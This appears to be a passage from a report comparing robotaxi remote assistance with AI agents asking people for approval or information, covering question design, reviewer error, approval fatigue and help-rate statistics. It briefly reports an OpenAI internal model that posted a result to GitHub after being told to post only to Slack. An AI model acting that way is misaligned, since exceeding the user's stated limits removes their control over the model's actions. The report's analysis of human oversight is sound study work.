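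Live video from the car helps the remote human understand the situation, and Zoox's tool also shows what the automated driving system intends to do. Most licensed drivers have years of practice reading such scenes. To understand an AI agent's question, the responder mostly needs a history of the files it opened, the results it got and the options it dropped. The agent can present that history as text, but the responder has to read it.

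Waymo can send a question about cones to any certified worker who is free, because the answer depends on what is in the street. The answer to the agent's question about coupons depends on what the shop's owner wants, so a colleague couldn't give it, whatever their programming skills or training. Sometimes even the user can't answer an agent's questions. Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that DeepSeek-v2 often asked for implementation details that the person reporting a bug was unlikely to know.

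A company can score its responders because it is usually clear soon after a responder replies whether the car got past the cones. Quick feedback doesn't prevent all harm, as the school bus error showed. An agent's mistake may take much longer to appear. A wrong time zone might go unnoticed until the monthly totals don't match the accounts, and customers who receive two discounts by mistake rarely complain.

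The coupon answer also affects more than the answer about cones, because it becomes a rule in the shop's software that applies to every order, and the agent may build other features on top of it. Other agent questions are as local as the driving ones. If an agent asks whether a draft letter should open with "Dear Anna" or "Hi Anna", a wrong answer spoils one line.

### Two agent questions in full

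Suppose an agent that maintains an online shop's database wants to delete old login sessions, the records that keep customers logged in. It sends an engineer a request of about 60 words for permission to run one command, `DELETE FROM sessions WHERE last_used < '2026-01-01'`. In the request, the agent explains that the command will delete 41,200 records from the live database, that affected customers will only have to log in again, and that a backup finished an hour ago.

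This request comes close to a driving question. The engineer can approve it, refuse it or ask for a change, and it contains the facts needed to choose. Anyone who knows the shop's database could answer. The engineer can immediately check the number of deleted records to see whether the command did what the agent predicted, and the backup limits the damage if it did not.

Without those extra facts, the same command takes much more work to judge. The engineer has to find out whether the database is live, count the records and look for a backup, which could take several minutes. Even the complete request doesn't include whether the deletion makes sense as a step in the larger task. If the deletion is meant to fix a login fault that has a different cause, the engineer may rightly approve it as harmless, but the fault will remain.

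The second example extends one from Wang and colleagues, in which a manager's purchasing agents lack a specification such as the longest acceptable delivery time. The manager asks an agent to buy 200 chairs for a new office "at a good price, in time for the opening on 1 March". In hour three, after comparing 14 suppliers, the agent asks, "Supplier B charges $148 per chair and delivers on 27 February. Supplier C charges $171 and delivers on 14 February. Which one should I order from?"

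The question is shorter than the database request and has only two answers. To choose between them, the manager has to weigh a saving of $4,600 against the risk of a late delivery. But the manager also needs to know that the agent dropped Supplier A from the options in the first hour. Supplier A charges $129 a chair and would deliver 140 chairs by 1 March and the other 60 two weeks later. The agent had assumed that all 200 chairs had to arrive by the opening, because the manager never mentioned that only 120 people are moving in on 1 March, with the rest following in April. Supplier A is therefore the best choice, and it is $3,800 cheaper than B.

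No other trained person could have spotted this without knowing the moving plans. If the manager picks B and the chairs arrive on time, nobody may ever find out that the company overpaid.

The table estimates how long each request takes to answer. The figures are illustrative and assume a reading speed of 240 words per minute.

| Step | Database command | Chair order |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | 15 seconds | 10 seconds |
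| Recall the task | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Read the background | None needed | 2 minutes 30 seconds, for 600 words of supplier notes |
| Check the details | 10 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Decide | 5 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Total | 35 seconds | 9 minutes 40 seconds |

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a rough check on the table's estimate of five and a half minutes to read and check 600 words of supplier notes. It timed 180 people as they reviewed an assistant's recommendations of about 200 words on everyday decisions such as choosing an apartment. They spent an average of 55 to 81 seconds reviewing each recommendation, depending on whether the assistant had asked them questions beforehand. They then took another 60 to 81 seconds to decide what to change, write any request for changes and rate their confidence. At that rate, the supplier notes would take six to eight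 minutes. The participants were paid to judge invented scenarios, so a manager spending a company's money might well take longer.

The chair question is worth asking even though it takes much longer to answer. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour, ten minutes cost $10, which is little next to $3,800. Under the cost rule, h, the responder's chance of giving a wrong answer, matters more. A manager who gets the ten-second version of the question and sees only B and C will almost certainly choose wrongly, whereas the ten-minute version can lead to the right answer.

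### Whether answers improve the work

Experiments that compare agents with and without answers to their questions mostly find that answers help, but how much they help depends on the agent. Vijayvargiya and colleagues tested agents on software repairs where they had to question a simulated user instead of working from a full bug report. Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 recovered up to 80% of the success rate they had with full reports, while DeepSeek-v2 recovered 59% and Llama 3.1 70B recovered 54%.

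Qwen 3 Coder asked an average of 6.02 questions per repair task and Claude Sonnet 4 asked 4.03, yet they solved similar shares of the tasks. Qwen sometimes asked where the faulty files were, got the answer, and then searched the code for them anyway. Answering such a question wastes the human's time, even if the reply is quick and accurate.

The benefit also depends on when the answer arrives. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* removed information from tasks, then supplied it at fixed points in the agent's work, whether or not the agent had asked. One set had short tasks that required several software tools. When the missing information was the goal, the chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts was 0.78 if the agent received it 10% of the way through, 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%. The chance was 0.40 for agents that never received it and 0.80 for those that had it from the start.

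The missing fact in the chair order is more like a constraint, and late information about constraints kept more of its value. In a set of coding tasks, the chance of success was 0.81 when the constraint arrived 10% of the way through and 0.68 when it arrived at 90%, compared with 0.56 without it. These results contradict the researchers' conclusion, in their abstract, that any answer after the midpoint is worse than none. The manager's answer would still be useful in hour three, but the agent would have to go back to supplier A, which it had dropped two hours earlier and which might have sold the chairs to someone else by then.

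Answers supplied bit by bit help an agent much more than no answers, but they don't fully replace complete instructions at the start. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) used a simulated user, modelled on real coding sessions, who began with incomplete instructions, revealed the requirements gradually, inspected the work and asked for revisions. The strongest models took more turns but solved roughly half as many tasks as when they received all the requirements upfront.

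Nearly all these experiments use simulated users, so they may overstate or understate the value of asking. Vijayvargiya and colleagues' simulated user replied that it didn't have the information when asked about anything outside the bug report. The simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* were less reliable. Their answers added details that were not in the task 78% of the time and contradicted the task 9% of the time. Runs with a contradictory answer scored 0.14, and the others scored 0.29.

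*Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which a user and several agents share the work on a task, illustrates a different problem. Its developers gave a simulated user extra information about general research tasks and let the agents ask for help when they got stuck. The agents asked in only 10% of tasks, about 1.1 times in each, and accuracy improved. But they also relied on the simulated user for the final answer in 18% of tasks, so part of the gain came from the user doing the work.

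### Asking a better question

An agent can look for an answer before asking a human. Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, while DeepSeek and Qwen asked immediately, including about things they could have found in the code. The Sonnet models learned about as much with fewer questions.

Wang and colleagues work out when such a search should stop. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the company's records contain the missing fact, and that each search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 30% chance of success. With each failure, the next search's chance falls, to about 21%, then 14%, then 8%, because it becomes more likely that the fact isn't there. Eventually, asking is worth more than searching again. In their model, the agent can also keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer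 first. Waymo's cars do something similar when they resolve a request before a responder replies.

When the agent does need to ask, it can offer options. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, each option stated a benefit and a drawback so that people could answer from their own priorities. Half the participants answered two such questions before seeing a recommendation, and half answered none. Those who answered questions were more satisfied but less careful. When a recommendation broke a requirement stated in the scenario, they accepted it unchanged 52% of the time, compared with 39% for the other group.

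Part of that difference may reflect a better match to their preferences, because they also accepted more of the correct recommendations. But that doesn't explain why people who had answered questions accepted 60% of faulty recommendations when the fault concerned a topic they had been asked about, and 43% when it concerned something else. In one scenario, a smart lock had to be installed within a week. A participant could tell the assistant they preferred to install it themselves, and receive a plan that respected this preference but took two weeks. People seem to have assumed that the assistant had got the installation right because they had discussed it. The two options in the chair question could similarly make the choice between B and C look like the only thing left to settle.

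An agent can also propose a default, as Motional's vehicles do when they send a plan for approval. The purchasing agent might write that it will order from B unless the manager prefers C. This saves the manager from drafting a plan, but it makes the manager more likely to accept a bad one. Motional's ADS can still reject a plan that a human has approved, but nothing would stop the chair order once the manager agreed.

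Summaries reduce how much the user has to read. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a version of Magentic-UI with 12 employees of a technology firm. In this version, the user sees the agent's plan as a list of steps and can open each one to see its actions. For the chair order, the most useful part of a summary would be a list of the suppliers the agent dropped and why, because leaving it out would save the manager two minutes but hide the cheapest offer.

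Asking several questions together, or batching, spares the user repeated interruptions. *Asking Questions the Right Way* (2026) reports a very small study of a system that asks its questions before it starts work. People needed an average of 6.25 exchanges with the model without the system, including 2.75 to correct mistakes, but only one exchange and no corrections with it. Total time hardly changed, at 44.0 minutes without the system and 46.5 with it, so answering the questions apparently took about as long as correcting the mistakes.

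An agent can batch only the questions it can foresee. The purchasing agent could not ask about B and C before it had their prices. It also had little reason to ask at the outset whether all 200 chairs had to arrive by 1 March, since it didn't yet know that the answer would matter. The best time to ask was in the first hour, when the agent was about to rule out the cheapest offer by assuming that they did. It could have asked: "Supplier A is $19 cheaper per chair than the next best, but 60 chairs would arrive two weeks after the opening. Is that acceptable?" The manager could have answered in under a minute. Much of the difficulty in hour three arose because the agent had worked for two hours from a guess it had not mentioned.

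One answer can also serve many requests. After the San Francisco blackout, Waymo added a way to mark a whole region as without power. This gives its cars more context at dark traffic signals, so they send fewer requests for confirmation. An engineer can similarly replace dozens of an agent's approval requests with one standing rule that allows all deletions in a test database.

### Making the domain smaller

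Standing rules suggest a more general solution, which is to restrict what the agent does until most of its questions are narrow. Robotaxis already work this way, driving only within their operational design domain. A purchasing agent limited to approved suppliers, standard products and a fixed budget would mostly ask whether it could exceed the budget or accept a late delivery. The company could then catalogue these requests, train several people to answer them and measure how well they did. Wang and colleagues mention the customer-service agents of OpenTable, a restaurant booking company, which use defined knowledge resources and follow rules about when to pass a case to a person. OpenTable can adjust the thresholds when it is short of staff. On this view, a general-purpose agent asks hard questions because its work is not restricted in this way, and a robotaxi sent onto every road in all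 weather would ask them too.

This argument works well for questions that a rule can settle. A shop can decide once whether coupons and loyalty discounts combine, and its agents never need to ask again. The argument works less well for the chair order. If the manager had written a rule that every delivery must be complete by the opening date, the agent would have dropped Supplier A without asking, which would have cost the company $3,800. A rule that allowed late chairs would have been wrong for an office where everyone moved in on the first day. Somebody has to know the moving plans and see that they matter, even if the agent is restricted to approved suppliers.

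Even in driving, some requests don't fit a preset list of questions. When the police officer in Austin needed a Waymo car moved from the scene of a shooting, a multiple-choice question would not have helped. The officer had to talk with Waymo, though Axios reports that the episode lasted less than three minutes. Waymo can give such cases to a small team of senior staff because most requests are simpler. A general-purpose agent has no such team, and the person who understands the task best is usually the one who delegated it to save time.

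Still, agents could avoid many of their current questions without a smaller domain or a better responder. The agents in *PersonaCUABench*, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, asked 609 questions. Of these, 53% concerned a requirement the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement. Some of the 53% may have been sensible checks before an important action, but the agents could have answered many of the others by rereading their instructions. Only 24% asked for something the user had left out, and those are the questions for which an agent most needs a person.

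## When the human answer is wrong

A system can ask a sensible question at the right moment and still do the wrong thing because the person who answers makes a mistake. The cost rule accounts for this with h, the responder's error rate, which it treats as known and constant. In practice, h depends on what the responder can see and how many requests they have already handled.

### A school bus in Austin

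At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and its two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on the driver's side, were out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop for these signals and stay stopped. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, describes what happened next in a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

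An empty oncoming Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars in the lane beside the Waymo car passed the bus. The Waymo car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed before a responder in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. There was no crash.

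This question was about as easy to answer as a question can be. It had two possible answers, the weather was clear, and most drivers can recognise a school bus. Its one obvious flaw was that it asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active, so a "No" could have applied to either.

The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause, and their preliminary account does not explain the responder's answer. The right fix depends on the reason, since poor video would call for a better display and a misunderstood rule would call for more training. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* said the investigation would likely take 12 to 14 months, which would put the result in early 2027. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported that the NTSB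 was also looking into a Waymo car that passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the responder held an American driver's licence, whether a slow connection had delivered old information, and why the car followed the advice. A missing licence and a slow connection both look like weak explanations. Waymo's staff without American licences work overseas, and this responder worked in Michigan. The median delay between Waymo's cars and its American centres is about 150 milliseconds each way, and the bus had its arms out the whole time, so only a much longer fault in the video could have misled the responder. Why the car followed the advice still needs explaining.

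Waymo's cars had passed school buses before, for a different reason. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes those incidents to a software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025. The cars are designed to avoid holding up buses. After the release, some of them stopped for a school bus, then drove on because their software wrongly determined that they were in its way. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault and updated the software in all the affected cars by 17 November.

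The car on East Oltorf Street should therefore have had the corrected software, and it did stop and wait until a person wrongly told it that it didn't need to. The correction improved the car's own judgement but could not prevent wrong answers from people. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The inquiry will look for the causes of the later incidents, which could include other wrong answers from people.

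### What the companies promised

The companies' letters are less uniform than Markey's staff suggested when they wrote that every company had claimed its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Interiano wrote that an Aurora truck would not accept an unsafe recommendation, and Nuro described a system that overrides inputs that could create a risk. Zoox made the strongest promise, that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". Tesla made no plain promise of this kind but described limits on what its operators can do, such as a cap on speed.

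Waymo's promise was narrower than Zoox's. McNamara wrote that Waymo's ADS is designed to "refuse path suggestions that are unsafe" and that the company tests this with every software release. Motional gave the example of an object in the planned path. These statements may well be true, but they concern paths, and the answer from Novi was a statement of fact. McNamara also wrote more generally that the ADS can reject suggestions when it determines this is appropriate, which leaves open whether it would detect a wrong one.

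### Checking a path and checking a fact

A car can check a proposed path against good evidence from its own sensors, which measure the positions of objects many times a second. It can detect objects even when it needs help choosing a route. In Waymo's video of the narrow street, the car needed help finding a way through, but it easily saw the cyclist who was about to cross the responder's route.

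On East Oltorf Street, the car asked a human because its images had left it unsure. It would have had to check the answer against those same images, and if it could have reliably identified a wrong answer that way, it would not have needed to ask.

A trusted answer can greatly change an uncertain system's estimate. Suppose the car puts the chance that the signals are active at 60%, and its responders answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. In 1,000 such encounters, the signals are active in 600, and responders wrongly say "No" in 6 of those. The signals are inactive in the other 400, and responders correctly say "No" in 396. So a "No" is wrong in 6 of 402 cases, and hearing one lowers the chance that the signals are active from 60% to about 1.5%.

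Even if the car had started out 95% sure that the signals were active, a "No" would have lowered that to 16%. The car would have to start out 99% sure for a "No" to leave it undecided, and it would then have little reason to ask.

Given so much trust in the responder, a car that follows the more likely answer will drive on. But the cost rule also weighs how bad a mistake would be. If waiting longer for the bus has a cost of 2 and wrongly passing it has a cost of 10,000, the car should move only when the chance that the signals are active is below 0.02%. At 1.5%, it should stay where it is or ask someone else. If a second responder also says "No", the chance that both are wrong falls to about 0.015%, just below the limit. That figure assumes the two people make mistakes independently, but they may make the same mistake if both watch the same poor video.

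The calculation also suggests checking a "No" a second time, because a mistaken "No" can put a child at risk. One responder's "Yes" is enough to keep the car stopped, since a mistaken "Yes" only causes a short wait.

Waymo noted in its recall report that a car passing a school bus could still detect and avoid people. That ability limits the harm a wrong answer can do, but the rule against passing is still needed to protect children who step out suddenly from in front of the bus. In one Austin incident, a driverless car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026).

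Waymo's chief safety officer said the company's cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. The other five vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street make this somewhat plausible, and he cited more than 10,000 violations a year by human drivers in the Austin school district. But human drivers far outnumber Waymo cars, so the comparison needs a violation rate per encounter, and he gave only "thousands" of encounters a week across the country.

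### When the remote human drives

A remote driver's mistake affects the car more directly than a remote assistant's, because the driver's commands move it. For example, Tesla has reported five low-speed collisions that happened while a remote operator was in control.

Tesla's precautions mainly limit how much damage a mistake can do. Before accepting a command, the system checks the quality of the connection and the condition of the car. At the 10 mph limit, a car has about a twelfth of the kinetic energy it would have at 35 mph, the speed limit on East Oltorf Street, but the operator can still steer it into a barrier.

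Tesla has not published how many takeovers there have been, and five collisions would be 1% of 500 takeovers but 0.01% of 50,000. Even a known rate would have to be compared with the risk of leaving a badly placed car where it is until a field worker arrives. The collisions do show that remote driving goes wrong in practice, which gives the other six companies a reason to keep the ADS in charge.

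### Approval fatigue and automation bias

When an agent asks for approval, it may have no doubt about its plan, and the human's job is to notice what is wrong with it. This is usually a different problem from the one on East Oltorf Street. Psychologists have long known that people are bad at catching a machine's mistakes when the machine is usually right.

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention from handling many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Suppose a coding agent asks to read a file, run a test and install a standard package, and the user reads each request and approves it. By the fiftieth request, the user has found every approval harmless so far and has learned that reading takes longer than clicking. If the fifty-first request would delete the live database, it appears in the same box with the same button, so the user may approve it without reading.

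Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own eyes. It can affect even the first request, when a user might see that a proposed payment goes to an unfamiliar account but assume that the agent has checked it. Automation bias and fatigue often occur together, but they need different remedies. Sending fewer requests reduces fatigue, while a user with automation bias needs a reason to doubt the particular request.

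Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. This rate alone can't show whether users reviewed the requests carefully, though people often cite it as evidence of fatigue. The table shows two invented reviewers who each receive 1,000 requests, 50 of them harmful.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
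| Harmful requests refused | 45 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Harmless requests refused | 25 of 950 | 65 of 950 |
| Share of all requests approved | 93% | 93% |
| Harmful actions allowed | 5 | 45 |

The careless reviewer might refuse harmless requests because they arrive at a bad moment or look unfamiliar. Both reviewers have the same approval rate, but the careless one lets through nine times as many harmful actions. To tell the two reviewers apart, a company has to know which requests were harmful, and that usually takes an experiment.

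Zheng and colleagues' experiment comes close, because the researchers knew which recommendations were faulty. People accepted 39% to 52% of the faulty ones unchanged. Each participant was paid to review the recommendation and had the requirement in front of them, so long hours of routine approvals cannot explain the result. An employee with a queue of requests would probably do worse.

A clearer display may not prevent wrong answers. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, people who used the improved view of an agent's steps found errors faster and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence is a problem for a safety check, because a reviewer who feels sure has less reason to look again.

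Fatigue also changes the cost rule, because h now rises with the number of requests. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day, of which 2 are harmful. If it asks about all of them, and a tired user catches only 30% of the harmful ones, 1.4 harmful actions get through each day. If it asks only about the 20 riskiest actions, which include 80% of the harmful ones, and an attentive user catches 85% of those, the user misses 0.24 and the agent never asks about another 0.4. The total is 0.64, less than half as many. These numbers are invented, and the result depends on the agent being able to pick out the risky actions, since any harmful ones among the other 180 go through unchecked.

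### Who has the last word

The ADS can reject a responder's advice, whereas an agent's responder is usually the person it works for. But the vehicle's power to reject advice mostly lets it hold back. When a Waymo car rejects a proposed path, it waits. Motional's vehicles need both the responder's approval and a successful check of the road before an unusual manoeuvre, so a bad plan goes ahead only if the responder and the vehicle both miss the problem. If the responder misses 10% of bad plans and the vehicle independently misses 5%, both miss only 0.5%.

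An agent can follow the same pattern. It should obey a user's refusal, because the files, money or reputation at stake belong to the user. An approval lets the agent act, but it can wait if it has learned something new. It may always do less than the user allowed and come back with a question, but it may not do more. OpenAI's internal model broke this rule when it published its result on GitHub after the user had told it to post only to Slack.

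An agent should question an approval when it has relevant evidence that the user didn't have. Suppose the engineer at the online shop approves the deletion of 41,200 old login sessions, and the agent counts the records again just before running the command and finds 412,000. The agent should stop and report the new number, because the engineer approved a much smaller deletion. This recount is the closest an agent comes to the vehicle's check for obstacles, because the agent can measure the number directly instead of relying on the engineer's judgement.

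Users can also be wrong about facts, like the simulated users in *PersonaCUABench* who named a year for which the website had no data. The agent should have told them so and asked whether 2024 would do. A user's answer about their own wishes is harder to dispute. If the user says the invoice should go to Anna in accounts, the agent has little basis for disagreeing unless the answer conflicts with something the user said earlier. For example, the manager who is buying chairs might set a limit of $30,000 and then choose Supplier C, whose chairs would cost $34,200. The agent could find out with one short question whether the manager had raised the budget or forgotten it.

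Once the user has seen the evidence and confirmed the choice, the agent should normally carry it out, even if it would have chosen differently. The exception is an action that would seriously harm someone else, since the user's authority covers only their own affairs. An agent that keeps arguing about ordinary choices takes the decision away from the user by wearing them down, and adds to the fatigue that makes them miss serious requests.

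### Which safeguards carry over

Robotaxi companies do not rely on the vehicle alone to catch wrong answers. They also control who may answer, although the controls vary.

A driver's licence is the most basic of them. Tesla requires its operators to have held an American licence for at least three years, and Aurora requires five years of driving history. Waymo accepts Philippine licences from its staff in the Philippines and trains them on local American road rules. Markey's staff reasonably objected to this, since road rules differ between countries. But the responder in Novi probably had a licence, which shows only that the holder once knew the rules.

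Waymo certifies responders by task, which is more specific. They must recertify every six months, and the company screens applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which is relevant when a responder has to judge whether a light on a video feed is red. Motional's training takes about 60 days. May Mobility's trainees start with simulations, then do supervised work with vehicles on private roads and later on public ones.

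A company could do the same for employees who review agents' work. Only engineers who have passed a test on database deletions would see the button to approve them. This works when a request requires skill, but not when the answer depends on what the user wants, because nobody can certify a manager in their own preferences. The company can still limit how much each person may authorise, as many firms already do with spending.

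Companies can also audit a sample of past answers. At Tesla, trained staff review randomly chosen help requests and decide whether the operator acted correctly. Waymo's team leads use sampled events in monthly coaching. If a responder gets 1% of answers wrong, an auditor who checks 100 answers has a 63% chance of finding at least one mistake, and would need to check about 300 for a 95% chance.

Random samples are poor at finding rare, serious errors. If one request in 10,000 concerns a school bus and responders get 1% of those wrong, an auditor would have to review a million random requests, on average, to find one such mistake. Auditors should therefore check every request of the most dangerous types and a small sample of the rest. With AI agents, they should likewise check a reviewer's decisions on payments and deletions more closely than those on file names.

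An agent's operator can go further and plant harmful requests to measure how often reviewers approve them, which the overall approval rate doesn't show. Airport security tests its staff this way by projecting images of weapons onto X-ray screens. The test also helps keep reviewers alert because they know that some requests are traps. The planted actions must not run even if someone approves them, and too many of them would waste the reviewers' time.

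After an error, Waymo immediately withdraws the responder's certification and requires remedial training. May Mobility turns the error into a simulation, counsels the person individually, and dismisses people whose mistakes persist. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its tools or procedures. Aurora's approach carries over best to agents, because a company can't decertify its customers but can rewrite a request that many of them wrongly approve, for instance by stating in the first line how many records would be deleted.

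Rest is harder to arrange for users of AI agents. May Mobility gives its remote staff ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo's responders can log out when tired, and the software then sends their requests to someone else. A user with several agents has no set shift and no colleague who could take over the questions that depend on the user's own wishes.

A second reviewer can help wherever someone else knows enough to judge, and many firms already require two signatures on large payments. Some developers use another model as the second reviewer. A second human doubles the time each request takes, so a company should reserve one for actions where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Independence matters as much here as in the school bus calculation. The second reviewer should answer before seeing the first reply and check the original records, since two people who read the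 same misleading summary are likely to approve the same bad action.

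## How often systems ask, and how that changes as they become more autonomous

Reviewers make more mistakes as requests pile up, so the help rate affects both the quality and the cost of their answers. People also use the rate to judge how autonomous a system is. Both uses depend on knowing what the rate counts, and the figures that Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, gave in November 2023 show how easily the rate can be misunderstood.

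### Cruise's five figures

A month earlier, a human driver in San Francisco had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California withdrew Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, and the company grounded its cars nationwide. The New York Times then published an investigation of Cruise. DSHR's Blog's *Robotaxi Economics* (2023) quotes its findings that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle and that workers intervened to help the cars every 2.5 to 5 miles.

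Kyle Vogt, Cruise's chief executive, responded in comments on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. A spokesperson gave CNBC more figures, bringing the total to five. Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023) reproduces the CNBC article.

| Figure | Who gave it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| One every 2.5 to 5 miles | Two people familiar with Cruise's operations | Interventions, according to the reporters, or help sessions that cars started, according to Vogt |
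| One every 4 to 5 miles | Cruise's spokesperson | Help sessions that driverless cars started |
| 2 to 4% of driving time | Vogt | Time with a help session open |
| One per 15 to 20 cars | Cruise's spokesperson | Remote assistants in relation to driverless cars on the road |
| 1.5 per car | The New York Times | All operations workers |

The first two figures are close, but they measure different things. Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles* quotes the newspaper's description of staff who had to "do something to remotely control a car". Vogt said the figure counted how often the cars started a session. He said many sessions ended before a person looked at them, because the cars often asked before they were certain they needed help, and many others were quick confirmations that it was all right to proceed. If he was right, people influenced the cars'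 driving less often than every 2.5 to 5 miles, but he did not say how much less.

The share of driving time spent in sessions depends on how long they last as well as how often they happen. Cruise's two figures, a session every four to five miles and 2 to 4% of driving time, are consistent with each other at a plausible city speed. If the cars averaged 10 mph, including stops, they would take 24 to 30 minutes to drive four to five miles, and each session would last roughly 30 to 70 seconds. A car would start about two sessions an hour, which roughly fits the "few times an hour" that Brad Templeton mentioned in his 2023 blog post *Cruise Reports Lots Of Human Oversight Of Robotaxis, Is That Bad?*

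The figure of one worker per 15 cars covers only remote assistants on duty at one moment. The figure of 1.5 per car, more than 20 times as high, covers all operations workers. Keeping one post filled around the clock takes about four people working 40 hours a week. For every 100 cars, Cruise would therefore have needed five to seven assistants on duty and 21 to 28 on the payroll, compared with 150 operations workers. Most of the 150 must have been doing other jobs, presumably including cleaning, charging and repairs.

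DSHR's Blog calculated that, at Uber drivers' pay rates, 1.5 workers per car would turn a robotaxi's cost advantage of $54 a day over a car with a driver into a disadvantage of $162. Templeton concluded that frequent help requests did not make the service commercially unviable. Both could be right, because eliminating the requests would have removed only a small part of that staff.

No one has independently checked these figures. The newspaper relied on two unnamed people for the mileage figure. Cruise supplied its own figure, and it had just lost its permits, partly because the state said it had misrepresented safety information. CNBC confirmed that Vogt wrote the Hacker News comments, but not that they were true. He had left Cruise by mid-November, according to Michigan Public (2023).

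Cruise also told CNBC that staff answered more than 98% of sessions within three seconds. That is hard to reconcile with Vogt's statement that the cars resolved many sessions before a person looked. Either the cars often resolved sessions within three seconds, or "answered" meant only that a session had reached someone's screen. The published figures aren't enough to tell which.

### What the companies withheld in 2026

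In his letter, Senator Markey asked the seven companies for the number of remote assistance sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which a human's input changed the vehicle's driving plan. That share would have distinguished requests for help from interventions, which Cruise's figures did not. No company answered either question.

Their reasons varied. Interiano wrote only that the frequency at Aurora "varies" and that the company was confident in its procedures. Tesla's letter skips part (c) of the question and mentions trade secrets at the end. Nuro cited security, privacy and proprietary information. May Mobility argued that its rate changes constantly as the technology improves and that, without standard definitions, the companies' numbers would not be comparable and could be misleading.

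Cruise's figures support May Mobility's point. A car that asks early and then often withdraws its questions would look worse than one that asks only when it is stuck, even if it needed fewer human answers. But this is a better reason to publish definitions with the numbers than to publish nothing. The industry has already agreed on a definition of remote assistance, and could also agree on what counts as a session.

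Waymo gave two arguments that are hard to reconcile. McNamara wrote that the raw number of requests is "not material to understanding the performance of the ADS", because the cars resolve most of them alone. He also wrote that the data Markey had asked for would give competitors deep insight into Waymo's engineering progress. If competitors could learn that much from the figures, so could the public. The competitive concern may still be genuine, but Waymo could address it by giving the figures to a regulator in confidence.

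Markey's staff want the rate because they see it as a measure of the cars' autonomy. They were most concerned about Tesla, since its operators can drive the cars as well as advise them. For Tesla, counting takeovers would be more useful than counting requests, because the ADS's own checks don't apply during a takeover.

McNamara said that improvements to the ADS have "materially reduced" Waymo's requests per mile, and he expects this to continue. He gave no starting rate, so readers can't tell whether it fell from one request every five miles to one every ten, or from one every 500 miles to one every 1,000. In either case, the total number of requests would still have risen if the fleet's mileage had more than doubled. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day so that it can schedule enough staff.

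### A ceiling from Waymo's staffing

Outsiders can use Waymo's published figures to calculate a limit on how many requests its responders can answer. According to Waymo, about 70 responders were on duty at any moment in February 2026, and its cars drove just over four million miles a week. Seventy responders on duty for 168 hours a week make 11,760 staff hours, so the cars drove about 340 miles per staff hour.

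The limit depends on how long an answer takes, which Waymo describes only as "a matter of seconds" on average. If each answer took 30 seconds, a responder who never paused could answer 120 requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles the cars drove. The table gives this distance for other assumptions.

| Time per answer | Responders always busy | Responders busy half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.9 miles | 1.9 miles |
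| 30 seconds | 2.8 miles | 5.7 miles |
| 2 minutes | 11.3 miles | 22.7 miles |

These are the highest rates the staff could sustain, and the true rate could be far lower. If people answered one request for every 100 miles, each responder would get three to four an hour and spend less than two minutes answering them. Waymo might still want 70 people on duty, because spare staff keep waits short. Some of the 70 also belong to the Event Response Team, whose calls to police and towing companies take much longer than 30 seconds.

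The calculated limit applies only to requests that people answer. If the cars resolved 80% of their requests alone, they could send one every 0.6 miles while people answered one every 2.8 miles. Responders would lose some time on requests that cars withdrew while the responders were reviewing them, which would lower the limit somewhat.

Waymo's cars gave about 400,000 rides a week, so they drove roughly ten miles per ride, including the miles without a passenger. At 2.8 miles per answer, a ride would involve three or four human answers, while at 100 miles per answer, nine rides in ten would involve none. Waymo's published figures are consistent with both rates, and with the rate of one session every four to five miles that Cruise gave for 2023. A help rate estimated from the number of staff therefore depends mostly on the assumptions used to calculate it.

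### How often coding agents ask

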